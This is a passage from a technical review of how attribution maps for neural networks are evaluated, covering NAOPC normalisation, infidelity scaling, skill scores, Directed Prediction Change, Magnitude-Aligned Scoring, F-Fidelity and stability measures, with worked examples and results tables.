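For the two linear models, comprehensiveness becomes (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1 and (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 1. Sufficiency becomes 0 for both, the best value. The wrong map for the second model gets (0.775 − 0.35) / 0.55 = 0.77. These calculations use the formula in the paper's algorithm. The equation in its text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead, which would give the best map 0 and the worst −1.

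Finding the limits is the difficult part. The exact version of NAOPC tries every order of removal, and a text of 12 words has 479 million orders. The search could need far fewer runs of the model, since the model's output depends only on which words are missing. There are 4,096 possible sets of missing words, so 4,096 runs give all the outputs needed to find the best and worst orders. But this number doubles with every extra word, so long texts still need an approximation.

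The approximate version uses beam search. At each step, it extends every partial order of features with each remaining feature and keeps only the B best results. The search runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower. This takes about B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for plain AOPC. With B = 5 and 100 features, that means 50,000 runs instead of 100, which took about a minute per text for the language model BERT on an A100 graphics card. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so the tester can reuse them for every method.

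A narrow beam can miss the true limits. In the "or" model, no single removal changes the output, so a search with B = 1 has no basis for choosing its first feature. If it starts with the third feature, it removes the fourth next and returns an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A perfect map would then get an NAOPC far above 1. Edin and colleagues recommend doubling B until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000, which takes about 1.4 million runs for a text of typical length. They suspect that interactions like those in the "or" model cause this.

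### What normalisation changed in practice

Edin and colleagues tested twelve small language models with 66 to 124 million parameters. All were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019. The five datasets covered film and business reviews (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp), news topics (AG-News) and logical relations between sentences (SNLI). The eight attribution methods included Integrated Gradients, LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and DecompX, which traces contributions through every component of a transformer. The researchers removed words by replacing them with the model's mask token.

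The limits differed as much as in the simple examples. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was typically around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB. The next table uses Kendall's rank correlation to compare rankings before and after normalisation on the longer texts. The correlation is 1 when the order stays the same and −1 when it reverses.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
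|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation reordered the models much more than it reordered the methods within a model, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The average correlation between rankings before and after normalisation was 0.73 for comprehensiveness and 0.66 for sufficiency for the model rankings, and 0.91 on both metrics for the method rankings. The figures for SNLI and AG-News are less certain because only three of the models were trained for each dataset, so a single swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

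Normalisation can change the ranking of methods only when researchers average scores over several inputs. On a single input, every method has the same limits, so normalisation keeps their order. Suppose the attainable range is 0.1 to 0.2 on one input and 0.1 to 0.9 on another. Method A scores 0.20 and 0.60, and method B scores 0.12 and 0.72. B has the higher raw average, 0.42 against 0.40. After normalisation, A averages 0.81 and B averages 0.49, because the first input now counts as much as the second.

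NAOPC also has a weakness that plain AOPC lacks. It searches for the order that damages the output most, and that order may work by producing strange inputs that confuse the model. Zhang and McMillan's unconstrained search for high insertion scores found maps of this kind for images. If the upper limit comes from such an order, a faithful map will look mediocre. This might partly explain why, on Yelp, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and only 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest another reason, that RoBERTa's processing fits the assumptions of the attribution methods less well. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

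Normalisation also doesn't make up for a poor choice of replacement. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-sequence token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were then similar, probably because this token disturbs the model wherever it appears. *Back to the Baseline* describes how the replacement value affects method rankings. NAOPC can't correct this effect because it preserves the order of methods on each input.

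Researchers need NAOPC, or an equivalent normalisation, to compare AOPC scores across models, even models that differ only in their random seed, and to judge whether a single score is high. Plain AOPC is usually enough to rank methods for one model, provided that a few inputs with a wide range of possible scores don't dominate the average.

### Dividing by the model's initial confidence

A correction that needs less computation adjusts only for differences in confidence. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, mention normalising AOPC scores to make the measure less sensitive to the model's original confidence. The simplest version divides the drop in probability by the original probability. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) instead divides the drop after removing the top-ranked words by the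 drop after removing all the words.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.5. It gives one review 0.9 and another 0.6, and in each review only one word affects the probability. Removing that word lowers the probability by 0.4 in the first review and 0.1 in the second. Dividing each drop by the review's original probability gives 0.44 and 0.17, so the attribution map for the second review still looks worse. Dividing instead by the total drop from the review's original probability to the empty text's gives 1 for both.

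This takes only one extra run of the model per input. It is worth doing when the inputs or models differ in confidence and searching for the limits would take too much computation. It doesn't help when models differ in how many features they use. Both linear models start at 1 and end at 0, so their scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90. The ratio also becomes meaningless if the probability hardly falls, or rises, when all the words are removed.

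### Infidelity and its scaling factor

AOPC ignores the sizes of the attribution scores. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, uses them to predict how much the output will change:

infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φ is the attribution map and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The product Iᵀφ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution score. Infidelity is the average squared error when this sum is used to predict the change in the model's output, so lower is better.

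Two differences of unit can distort it. One is between local and reference-based methods. For the same model, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), removing the second feature gives I = (0, 10). The gradient (3, 1) correctly predicts a drop of 10. Gradient times input gives (3, 10) and predicts a drop of 100, because its scores already include the feature's value. The tester should therefore describe the removal as (0, 1) for this method. Captum, a widely used attribution library, has a setting that does this by dividing each change by the feature's distance from the reference input.

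What remains is a difference in overall scale. Grad-CAM's scores, for instance, have no fixed total. Yeh and colleagues therefore multiply each map by a factor β before they calculate infidelity, and Gevaert and colleagues write out the formula. Let p = Iᵀφ be the predicted change and d = f(x) − f(x − I) the actual change. The error is then

E[(βp − d)²] = β²E[p²] − 2βE[pd] + E[d²].

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best factor:

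β = E[pd] / E[p²].

If someone multiplies the whole map by a number k, then p becomes kp and β becomes β/k. The product βp stays the same, and so does the infidelity. A method therefore gains or loses nothing by reporting its scores in different units. Inserting β into the error gives

scaled infidelity = E[d²] × (1 − c²), where c = E[pd] / √(E[p²] × E[d²]).

The number c is the cosine similarity between the predicted and the actual changes. For a given model, input and set of changes, E[d²] is the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on c².

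Because the formula squares c, reversing every sign in a map doesn't change its score. In the example above, the maps (3, 10), (300, 1000) and (−3, −10) all get a perfect infidelity of 0, with β equal to 1, 0.01 and −1 respectively, even though the last map has the sign of every contribution wrong. Reporting β next to the infidelity, or requiring β to be positive, would expose the error.

Errors that vary between images can also go undetected. InterpretDL, another attribution library, calculates a separate β for each map, so a method gets no penalty if its scores are ten times too large on one image and ten times too small on the next. Using one β per method for the whole dataset would still remove the difference in units but reveal this inconsistency.

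A map with no information about which features matter can also score well. Suppose removing one feature lowers the output by 0.9 for half of the features and by 1.1 for the others. A uniform map predicts the same drop every time, and β sets this prediction to 1. The infidelity is 0.01, compared with 1.01 for a map of zeros, so the uniform map seems almost perfect. DFKI, a German AI research centre, groups infidelity with faithfulness correlation in its catalogue of metrics. Faithfulness correlation doesn't have this problem because it uses Pearson correlation, which is undefined for a uniform map.

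The scaling factor doesn't make infidelity comparable across models or datasets, because E[d²] depends on how much the model's output changes. In Yeh and colleagues' results, gradient times input had an infidelity of 2.38 on MNIST, 15.99 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. The map optimised for the same test scored 0.46, 2.27 and 0.04. Gradient times input was about five to seven times worse than this map on all three datasets, although its infidelity was 64 times higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Dividing by E[d²] would remove much of the difference between datasets and give a score between 0 and 1.

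Rescaling the scores cannot remove the influence of the chosen changes, because the distribution of I largely determines which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey point out that the map with the lowest infidelity solves a least-squares problem defined by that distribution. Yeh and colleagues prove that this map approaches the gradient if I is a tiny change to one feature, equals occlusion if I removes one feature completely, and gives the Shapley value for a certain distribution over sets of features.

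Infidelity can identify useful maps when the distribution of changes is suitable. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it. Sixteen participants looked at the maps and tried to tell which part the model used. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient (infidelity 0.55), 53% with Integrated Gradients (0.35) and 88% with the map that minimised infidelity (0.00). The changes in this test removed either the half with the picture or the half with the caption, the same two parts that participants had to choose between. In most applications the tester doesn't know in advance which parts to compare.

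Scaling is necessary when using infidelity to compare methods whose scores have different units. If every method is meant to give contributions in the unit of the target score, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, scaling is unnecessary and hides real errors, such as a map whose values are ten times too large.

### Scoring against a random map

The uniform map's good result shows why a score needs a point of comparison. Weather forecasters have long used skill scores, which measure how far a forecast improves on a simple reference forecast. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied the idea to attribution maps:

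skill = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score).

A skill of 0 means the method scored the same as a map of random numbers, and a skill of 1 means it got the perfect score. When the perfect score is 0, as for many stability measures, the formula simplifies to 1 − score / random score.

In the pointing game described earlier, a random pixel hits the box in 61% of the images. Grad-CAM's 93% on ViT-B/16 therefore becomes a skill of 0.82, while attention rollout's 64% becomes 0.08. Grad-CAM's 55% on EfficientViT-B2 becomes −0.15.

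Bommer and colleagues needed a common scale because they used ten metrics with different ranges. A perfect score is 1 on some and 0 on others, and one metric has no limit on how bad a score can be. They explained two networks that predict the decade from a map of global temperatures. Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient times input scored well on stability, faithfulness and concentration of the attribution scores, but did worse when the researchers randomised the weights or explained a different class. The gradient and SmoothGrad were about as stable and reacted more strongly to randomisation, but were less faithful.

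The random map has to score badly on the metric. Random maps score almost perfectly in a weight-randomisation check, for example, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero. Bommer and colleagues therefore designed their random reference to violate the assumptions of each property as strongly as possible. For images, the random map should also have the same resolution as the maps under test, because removing scattered pixels affects a network differently from removing whole patches.

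Skill scores and NAOPC correct different things, as the four simple models show. The table gives the AOPC for the worst, average and best order of removal.

| Model | Worst order | Average of all orders | Best order | NAOPC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "Or" model | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
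| "And" model | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

A skill score that treats 1 as perfect gives the two faithful linear maps 0.33 and 0.73, so it doesn't solve the original problem. NAOPC solves it, but gives a random map 0.33 for the "or" model and 0.67 for the "and" model. An NAOPC of 0.6 is therefore well above chance for the "or" model and below chance for the "and" model. Using the random score as zero and the highest attainable score as perfect corrects both faults.

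A map can score below chance without being bad. Cai and colleagues examined ROAR, a test that removes the top-ranked features from every image and then retrains the network. With 90% of the features removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on three image datasets. The removal left features with strongly negative scores in place, and the retrained networks could use them to recognise the class. When Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked features instead and retrained only the last layer, Integrated Gradients clearly beat random selection on all three datasets.

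Comparison with a random map takes little computation and belongs in any study that calls a method good in absolute terms or combines several metrics. It is unnecessary for ranking methods on a single metric and model if every method has the same random reference, because subtracting and dividing by the same numbers doesn't change the order.

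## Should a perturbation test take account of the direction of change?

Counting a fall in the target score in a map's favour suits maps of contributions but not gradients. A gradient shows whether the score rises or falls when a feature increases, and replacing a feature with its reference value sometimes increases the feature's value. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a test that takes the direction of change into account in *The Directed Prediction Change*.

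### Prediction Change

The test they modify is called Prediction Change. It has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with its reference value and subtract the old target score from the new one, so that a fall is negative.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature has its reference value.
4. Return to the original input and repeat the process in the opposite order.

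The first order is "most relevant first" and the second "least relevant first". Iselborn and colleagues score a map by the gap between the two curves and give early steps more weight. With equal weights, the gap is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both measured as AOPC, so a larger gap is better. Similar combinations are still common; for example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

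This example uses the linear model f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − x₄ at the input (−1, 1, −1, 1), with zeros as the reference. The gradient is (4, 3, −2, −1) and gradient times input is (−4, 3, 2, −1). Both are correct, but the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, while gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes to the score relative to the reference. The table shows the total change in the target score after each replacement.

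| Map and order | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, highest first | −3 | −5 | −4 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Gradient times input, lowest first | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Gradient, highest first | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Gradient, lowest first | −2 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −1.75 |

Gradient times input has a gap of 6, the largest possible. The gradient has a gap of −3.5, worse than the average of 0 for random scores. At the input (1, −1, 1, −1) the gradient's gap would be 3.5, so its average over the two inputs is 0, the same as for random scores.

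The same cancellation happens in real data. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the test always perturbs the features in the same order. If the reference is the dataset mean, each feature's deviations from it average to zero, and so does the change in the logit at every step. In line with this, Iselborn and colleagues found that the gradient of their linear models did only marginally better than random scores on Prediction Change. They measured probabilities instead of logits, so the changes may not cancel exactly.

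### Sensitivity-n and the advantage of reference-based methods

A property called sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, helps explain why reference-based methods do so well. A map satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ aᵢ over S = f(x) − f(x without S).

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated Gradients satisfies sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features, because its scores add up to the whole change in output. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to make their scores add up this way pass such a test trivially.

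Satisfying the property for every n is much harder. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a reference of zeros, removing either feature, or both, lowers the output from 6 to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires a score of 6 for each feature, but sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to 6. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and one form of LRP satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

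Iselborn and colleagues prove that a map gets the best possible Prediction Change if, at each point on the way to the reference, it satisfies sensitivity-n for every n and keeps the same ranking. The proof covers Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on linear models but not on deep networks, so they ran an experiment on those. They removed the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) from Integrated Gradients, which leaves an average gradient and makes the method nearly local. This version consistently did worse on Prediction Change than the original on both of their deep networks.

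No method fully satisfies sensitivity-n on a nonlinear model, but a tester can measure how close each method comes. Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of input features at each size and correlated the sum of each set's attribution scores with the change in output from removing the set, averaging over 1,000 inputs per dataset. Occlusion did best with very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, the researchers recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. Because the sums include negative scores, the test also penalises wrong signs. On the image network Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods often got the signs wrong.

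### How Directed Prediction Change works

Directed Prediction Change multiplies each change in the target score by two signs:

directed change = sign(aᵢ) × sign(perturbation of feature i) × change in target score.

The model above covers the four possible cases. In the table, the sign of the perturbation is the sign of the original value minus the replacement.

| Feature | Gradient | Original value | Effect of replacement on the feature | Change in target score | Directed change |
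|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | Raises it | +4 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Lowers it | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | Raises it | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | Lowers it | +1 | −1 |

Ordinary Prediction Change treats features 2 and 4 correctly. Feature 2 is perturbed early and lowers the score, while feature 4, which has a negative gradient, is perturbed late and raises it. The test gives the wrong result for features 1 and 3, whose values are below the reference. Feature 1 is perturbed first but raises the score, and feature 3 is perturbed last but lowers it. The gradient predicted all four changes correctly, so all four directed changes are negative.

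Read literally, the printed formula takes the second sign from the feature's value after the replacement. In the experiments that value is 0, the mean of the standardised data, so every directed change would be zero. The sign must instead describe the direction of the replacement, but it could be the sign of xᵢ − bᵢ or of bᵢ − xᵢ, where bᵢ is the reference value that replaces xᵢ. On a linear model with weights wᵢ, the replacement changes the target score by −wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). For the correct gradient, using the sign of xᵢ − bᵢ turns this into −abs(wᵢ) × abs(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is never positive. Using the opposite sign would make every step count against the correct gradient.

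The tester must also choose whether to rank features by signed or absolute score. Ranking by signed score puts the features in the example in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, and the running total of the directed changes averages −7.25. Ranking by absolute score gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and an average of −7.5, the lowest any map can get. The correct explanation therefore scores best if the tester subtracts the replacement from the original value, ranks features by absolute score and replaces the highest-ranked first.

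This holds for the highest-first run alone. Iselborn and colleagues report the gap between the two runs, which can give a better score to a map with wrong signs. The map (4, 3, 2, 1) has the wrong sign for features 3 and 4, yet its gap is 5, compared with 2.5 for the correct gradient. In the lowest-first run, its errors turn early falls into early rises, which improve its score. Giving more weight to early steps doesn't solve this. On the highest-first run alone, the wrong map averages −5 and scores worse than the correct one.

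The size of each step matters too. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), the gradient correctly ranks x₁ first, but the directed changes are −3 for x₁ and −10 for x₂. A map that wrongly ranks x₂ first therefore produces the larger change earlier and scores better. Standardising the features makes their typical steps similar but doesn't equalise them for a single input. Small changes of equal size would solve this problem, and Iselborn and colleagues suggest local changes as future work.

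### Results on skin lesions and credit records

Iselborn and colleagues used 77,227 skin-lesion images, labelled malignant or benign, and 8,290 credit records with 20 features each. They trained a linear model and a deep network on each dataset. They tested seven attribution methods: the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and DeepSHAP. Random scores and an edge detector served as controls. Across the four models, they evaluated 4,744 configurations, about 95% of which were versions of LIME.

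On the linear models, the gradient now scored substantially better than the other methods. DeepSHAP often did worse than random scores on the linear credit model, but this doesn't show that its maps are wrong. A contribution wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) already includes the direction of the difference from the reference. Multiplying by that direction again gives a directed change of −abs(wᵢ) × (xᵢ − bᵢ), which averages to zero over the dataset. Directed Prediction Change therefore has the opposite bias to Prediction Change.

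The deep networks have no independent correct answer to check against, so Iselborn and colleagues compared the new metric, Directed Prediction Change, with infidelity. They used small random changes to the input so that infidelity would also test local behaviour. Lower scores are better for infidelity and higher scores are better for Directed Prediction Change, so a negative rank correlation means that the two metrics agree.

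| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit records, deep | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, deep | −0.42 | −0.64 |

Without LIME, the two metrics agree moderately to strongly. For LIME, they rank the configurations in nearly opposite orders on the deep credit model and are almost unrelated on the linear skin-lesion model. Iselborn and colleagues see agreement about the best configurations because few were unbeaten, meaning that no other configuration did at least as well on both metrics and better on one. The two credit models had 9 and 21 unbeaten configurations out of 729, and the two image models had 11 and 13 out of 1,536. These small numbers are not evidence of agreement, because two unrelated metrics would leave only about 7 of 729 or 8 of 1,536 unbeaten.

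Iselborn and colleagues attribute the odd LIME results to the infidelity measure. Most infidelity values lay in a very narrow range, and the worst were for configurations whose LIME scores were all close to zero because of excessive regularisation. These configurations had Directed Prediction Change values near zero, and some others ranked below them. The researchers prefer this order because a user can see that an empty map has failed, while a wrong map may look convincing. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the lower-ranked maps were wrong. Under the ordinary infidelity formula, a map with reversed signs does worse than a map of zeros, so if the zeros came last, the other maps must have predicted at least something about the small changes. Comparing LIME's scores with the linear models' known weights would have been a more direct check.

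The gain in speed is clearer. On the deep skin-lesion model, infidelity needed 640 runs of the model per image, while Directed Prediction Change needed 40, with 20 steps in each order. The median evaluation time fell from 5,714 to 577 seconds, a 9.91-fold speed-up. Directed Prediction Change uses no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same result. Prediction Change can use the same 40 runs, so reporting both requires no extra runs.

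The metric works less well on images, where it raised the scores of the nearly local version of Integrated Gradients by less than on credit records. One reason is that each of the 20 steps replaces about 2,500 pixels, and the metric adds up their attribution scores and their differences from the reference before taking the sign of each sum. Suppose a region has two pixels with gradients of 3 and −2 that lie 1 above and 2 below the reference. Replacing them lowers the target score by 3 + 4 = 7, as the gradients predict. But the gradients add up to 1 and the differences to −1, so the product of the signs is negative and the metric counts the drop of 7 against the correct map.

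### Checking the signs of contributions

Reference-based maps need a simpler check of direction, because removing a feature with a positive contribution should always lower the target score. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) remove the feature with the largest absolute score. They record a violation if its score is positive and the predicted class becomes more probable, or if its score is negative and the class becomes less probable.

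Raw attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction. They failed this test on 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying the weights by their gradients cut the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. The problem hardly affected other metrics. On one model that answers questions about images, raw attention had similar sufficiency scores whether or not the top feature had the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues suggest that metrics covering many features hide an error in the top one.

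Applying this test to a gradient would repeat the mistake of Prediction Change. In the four-feature example, the gradient would fail the test because replacing feature 1 raises the target score.

A map can be right about the importance of features but wrong about the direction of their effects, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's study of features inside GPT-2 shows. For the linear probe, the absolute SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the measured effects, but the signed scores had a correlation of only −0.05 with the signed effects. For the probe's own weights, the correlations were 0.10 for size and 0.41 for signed effects. The test strengthened each feature, and a weight predicts the direction of the resulting effect. The sign of a SHAP score also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. This comparison averaged the SHAP scores over many sentences, so positive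 and negative scores largely cancelled, leaving little information about direction.

### Should the size of the scores count?

Directed Prediction Change uses the order and signs of the scores but ignores their size. Changing the map (4, 3, −2, −1) to (400, 3, −2, −1) would leave the result the same. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, argue that a feature's score should be proportional to the change it causes in the output. Their metric, Magnitude-Aligned Scoring, compares two curves:

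- Mₖ is the probability of the explained class after k steps, stretched to run between 0 and 1.
- Dₖ is the share of the map's total absolute score that belongs to the features restored so far or, in a deletion test, to the features that remain.

The average distance between the curves serves as a penalty:

insertion score = average of Mₖ − average of abs(Mₖ − Dₖ)

deletion score = average of Mₖ + average of abs(Mₖ − Dₖ).

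A higher insertion score and a lower deletion score are better. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), gradient times input gives attributions of (3, 10). Restoring x₂ first recovers 77% of the output, which matches its 77% share of the total attribution, so there is no penalty. Adding 10 to both attributions gives (13, 20). An ordinary insertion test gives the same result because the order is unchanged, but x₂ now has only 61% of the total attribution, so the penalty at this step is the difference between 77% and 61%, or 0.16.

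The penalty can reverse a ranking. For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients had an ordinary insertion score of 0.992, against 0.975 for Guided Backpropagation. Subtracting their penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908.

Walker and colleagues tested Magnitude-Aligned Scoring on ImageNet and on satellite photographs. Adding a constant to the maps always changed its scores but, as expected, never changed those of the order-only metrics. The new metric also ranked three methods more consistently from image to image. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, agreement between the rankings (where 1 means every image gives the same ranking) rose from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion and from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion. The rankings also changed less when the reference image changed.

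Consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dₖ depends mostly on the map. If one method always produces cleaner maps than another, a metric that penalises spread-out scores will rank the two methods the same way on nearly every image, whatever the model does. Guided Backpropagation consistently came first with ResNet-101, but it failed the weight-randomisation check in 2018.

Proportionality is also ambiguous when features can replace each other. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two features is present. Restoring one feature recovers the whole output, so the map (1, 0) gets a better insertion score than (0.5, 0.5). Deleting one feature changes nothing, so (0.5, 0.5) gets the better deletion score. Walker and colleagues recommend also reporting the difference between the two scores, but here it is the same for both maps.

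Some researchers remove size from the comparison. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) does so by rescaling each map before calculating infidelity. Size can also distort tests that use each word's score to set how much of it to hide, because different maps then remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information.

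Magnitude-Aligned Scoring uses absolute scores, so it can't detect a map with every sign reversed. It complements the directed test but can't replace it.

| Metric | Uses signs | Uses sizes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Change | Only for the order | Only for the order | Which features lower the target score most when they take their reference values? |
| Directed Prediction Change | Yes | Only for the order | Which way does the target score move when a feature changes, and for which features does it move most? |
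| Violation test | Yes, for the top feature | Only to choose the top feature | Does the most important feature support the prediction or count against it? |
| Sensitivity-n correlation | Yes | Yes | Do the scores of a set of features predict the effect of removing the set? |
| Magnitude-Aligned Scoring | No | Yes | Is each feature's share of the map equal to its share of the effect? |

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish metrics that measure whether the scores predict changes in the output from metrics that measure whether the top features matter. Prediction Change is of the second kind, and taking account of signs or sizes makes a test more like the first. A comparison that includes gradients needs the directed test, but methods that estimate contributions should not be penalised for failing it.

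### Do altered inputs invalidate the test?

In all these tests, the target score may change only because the altered input looks unlike the training data. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Masking a random 5% of the input reduced its accuracy from 73.2% to 56.7%, and masking 10% reduced it to 41.8%. Much of the drop after removing top-ranked pixels could therefore occur whichever pixels were removed.

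ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network, but the shape of the removed area can reveal the class to the retrained network. ROAR also needs a new network for each attribution method. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes one copy of the network on randomly masked inputs, so the masks contain no information from any attribution map. In the experiments, the masks covered up to 10% of the input.

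During the test, F-Fidelity removes a random half of the top-ranked features, up to the maximum number masked during the copy's fine-tuning. In a 32 × 32 image, that limit is 102 of the 1,024 pixels, so if the map marks 400 pixels as important, the tester removes 102 of them instead of 200. The tester averages the result over 50 random draws. After fine-tuning, the ResNet's accuracy was still 73.0% with 10% of the input masked.

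Zheng and colleagues checked the test by taking maps from existing methods and replacing between 0% and 100% of each map with noise. The noisier the map, the less accuracy the network should lose when the top-ranked features are removed, so the ideal rank correlation between noise level and accuracy loss is −1. The table includes R-Fidelity, an earlier method that removes random parts of the top-ranked features without fine-tuning the network.

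| Dataset and original map | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity's ranking went in the right direction but still contained errors. In the other three rows R-Fidelity was already perfect, so removing fewer features at random seems to account for most of the improvement. On text, masking 10% of the words lowered one film-review classifier's accuracy by less than three percentage points, and ordinary removal ranked the maps perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss from random masking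 first and using the simpler test if the loss is small.

A drawback of fine-tuning is that the test then uses a different network from the one the map explains. Fine-tuning one network that detects boiler faults raised its accuracy on complete inputs from 82.2% to 86.4%, so its behaviour clearly changed. A feature that mattered to the original network may matter less to the fine-tuned copy. Adding noise to a map also has a limitation, because it shows only whether a test detects random errors, and real methods can make systematic ones.

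F-Fidelity counts correct predictions and assumes that attribution scores are never negative, so it doesn't test the direction of change. A tester could calculate directed changes on the fine-tuned copy, but for gradients it is simpler to change each feature by a small, equal amount. This keeps the input close to the training data, leaves the network unchanged and tests what a gradient measures, which is the effect of a small change in each feature.

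## How should the change between two attribution maps be measured?

A stability test measures the difference between two attribution maps, such as those from before and after a small change to the input, whereas a perturbation test tracks the model's output. Two maps can differ in the overall size of their scores, in the scores' proportions and signs, in the order of their features, in which features come top, or in where in the image the high scores lie, and no single number captures all of these differences.

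Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations of the same prediction to conflict. Twenty-one looked for different top features, 19 for different signs, 18 for a different order among the top features, and 16 for a different order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. The size of the scores hardly mattered, because 24 thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. That reason doesn't apply when one method explains two similar inputs, since both maps then have the same unit.

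### Eight measures and three changes

Suppose a map a = (3, 2, 1) changes in one of three ways. Doubling the scores gives b = (6, 4, 2), swapping the first two gives (2, 3, 1), and flipping the sign of the last gives (3, 2, −1). In the table, n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two maps. C is the number of feature pairs that are in the same order in both maps, and D is the number that are in opposite orders. The rank formulas assume no ties.

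| Measure | Formula | Doubling | Swap | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² | 3.74 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Normalised L1 distance | Σ abs(aᵢ / Σ abs(aⱼ) − bᵢ / Σ abs(bⱼ)) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Sign agreement (k = 3) | features in both top-k sets with the same sign / k | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
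| Kendall correlation | (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top-k overlap (k = 1) | features in both top-k sets / k | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SSIM | see below | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

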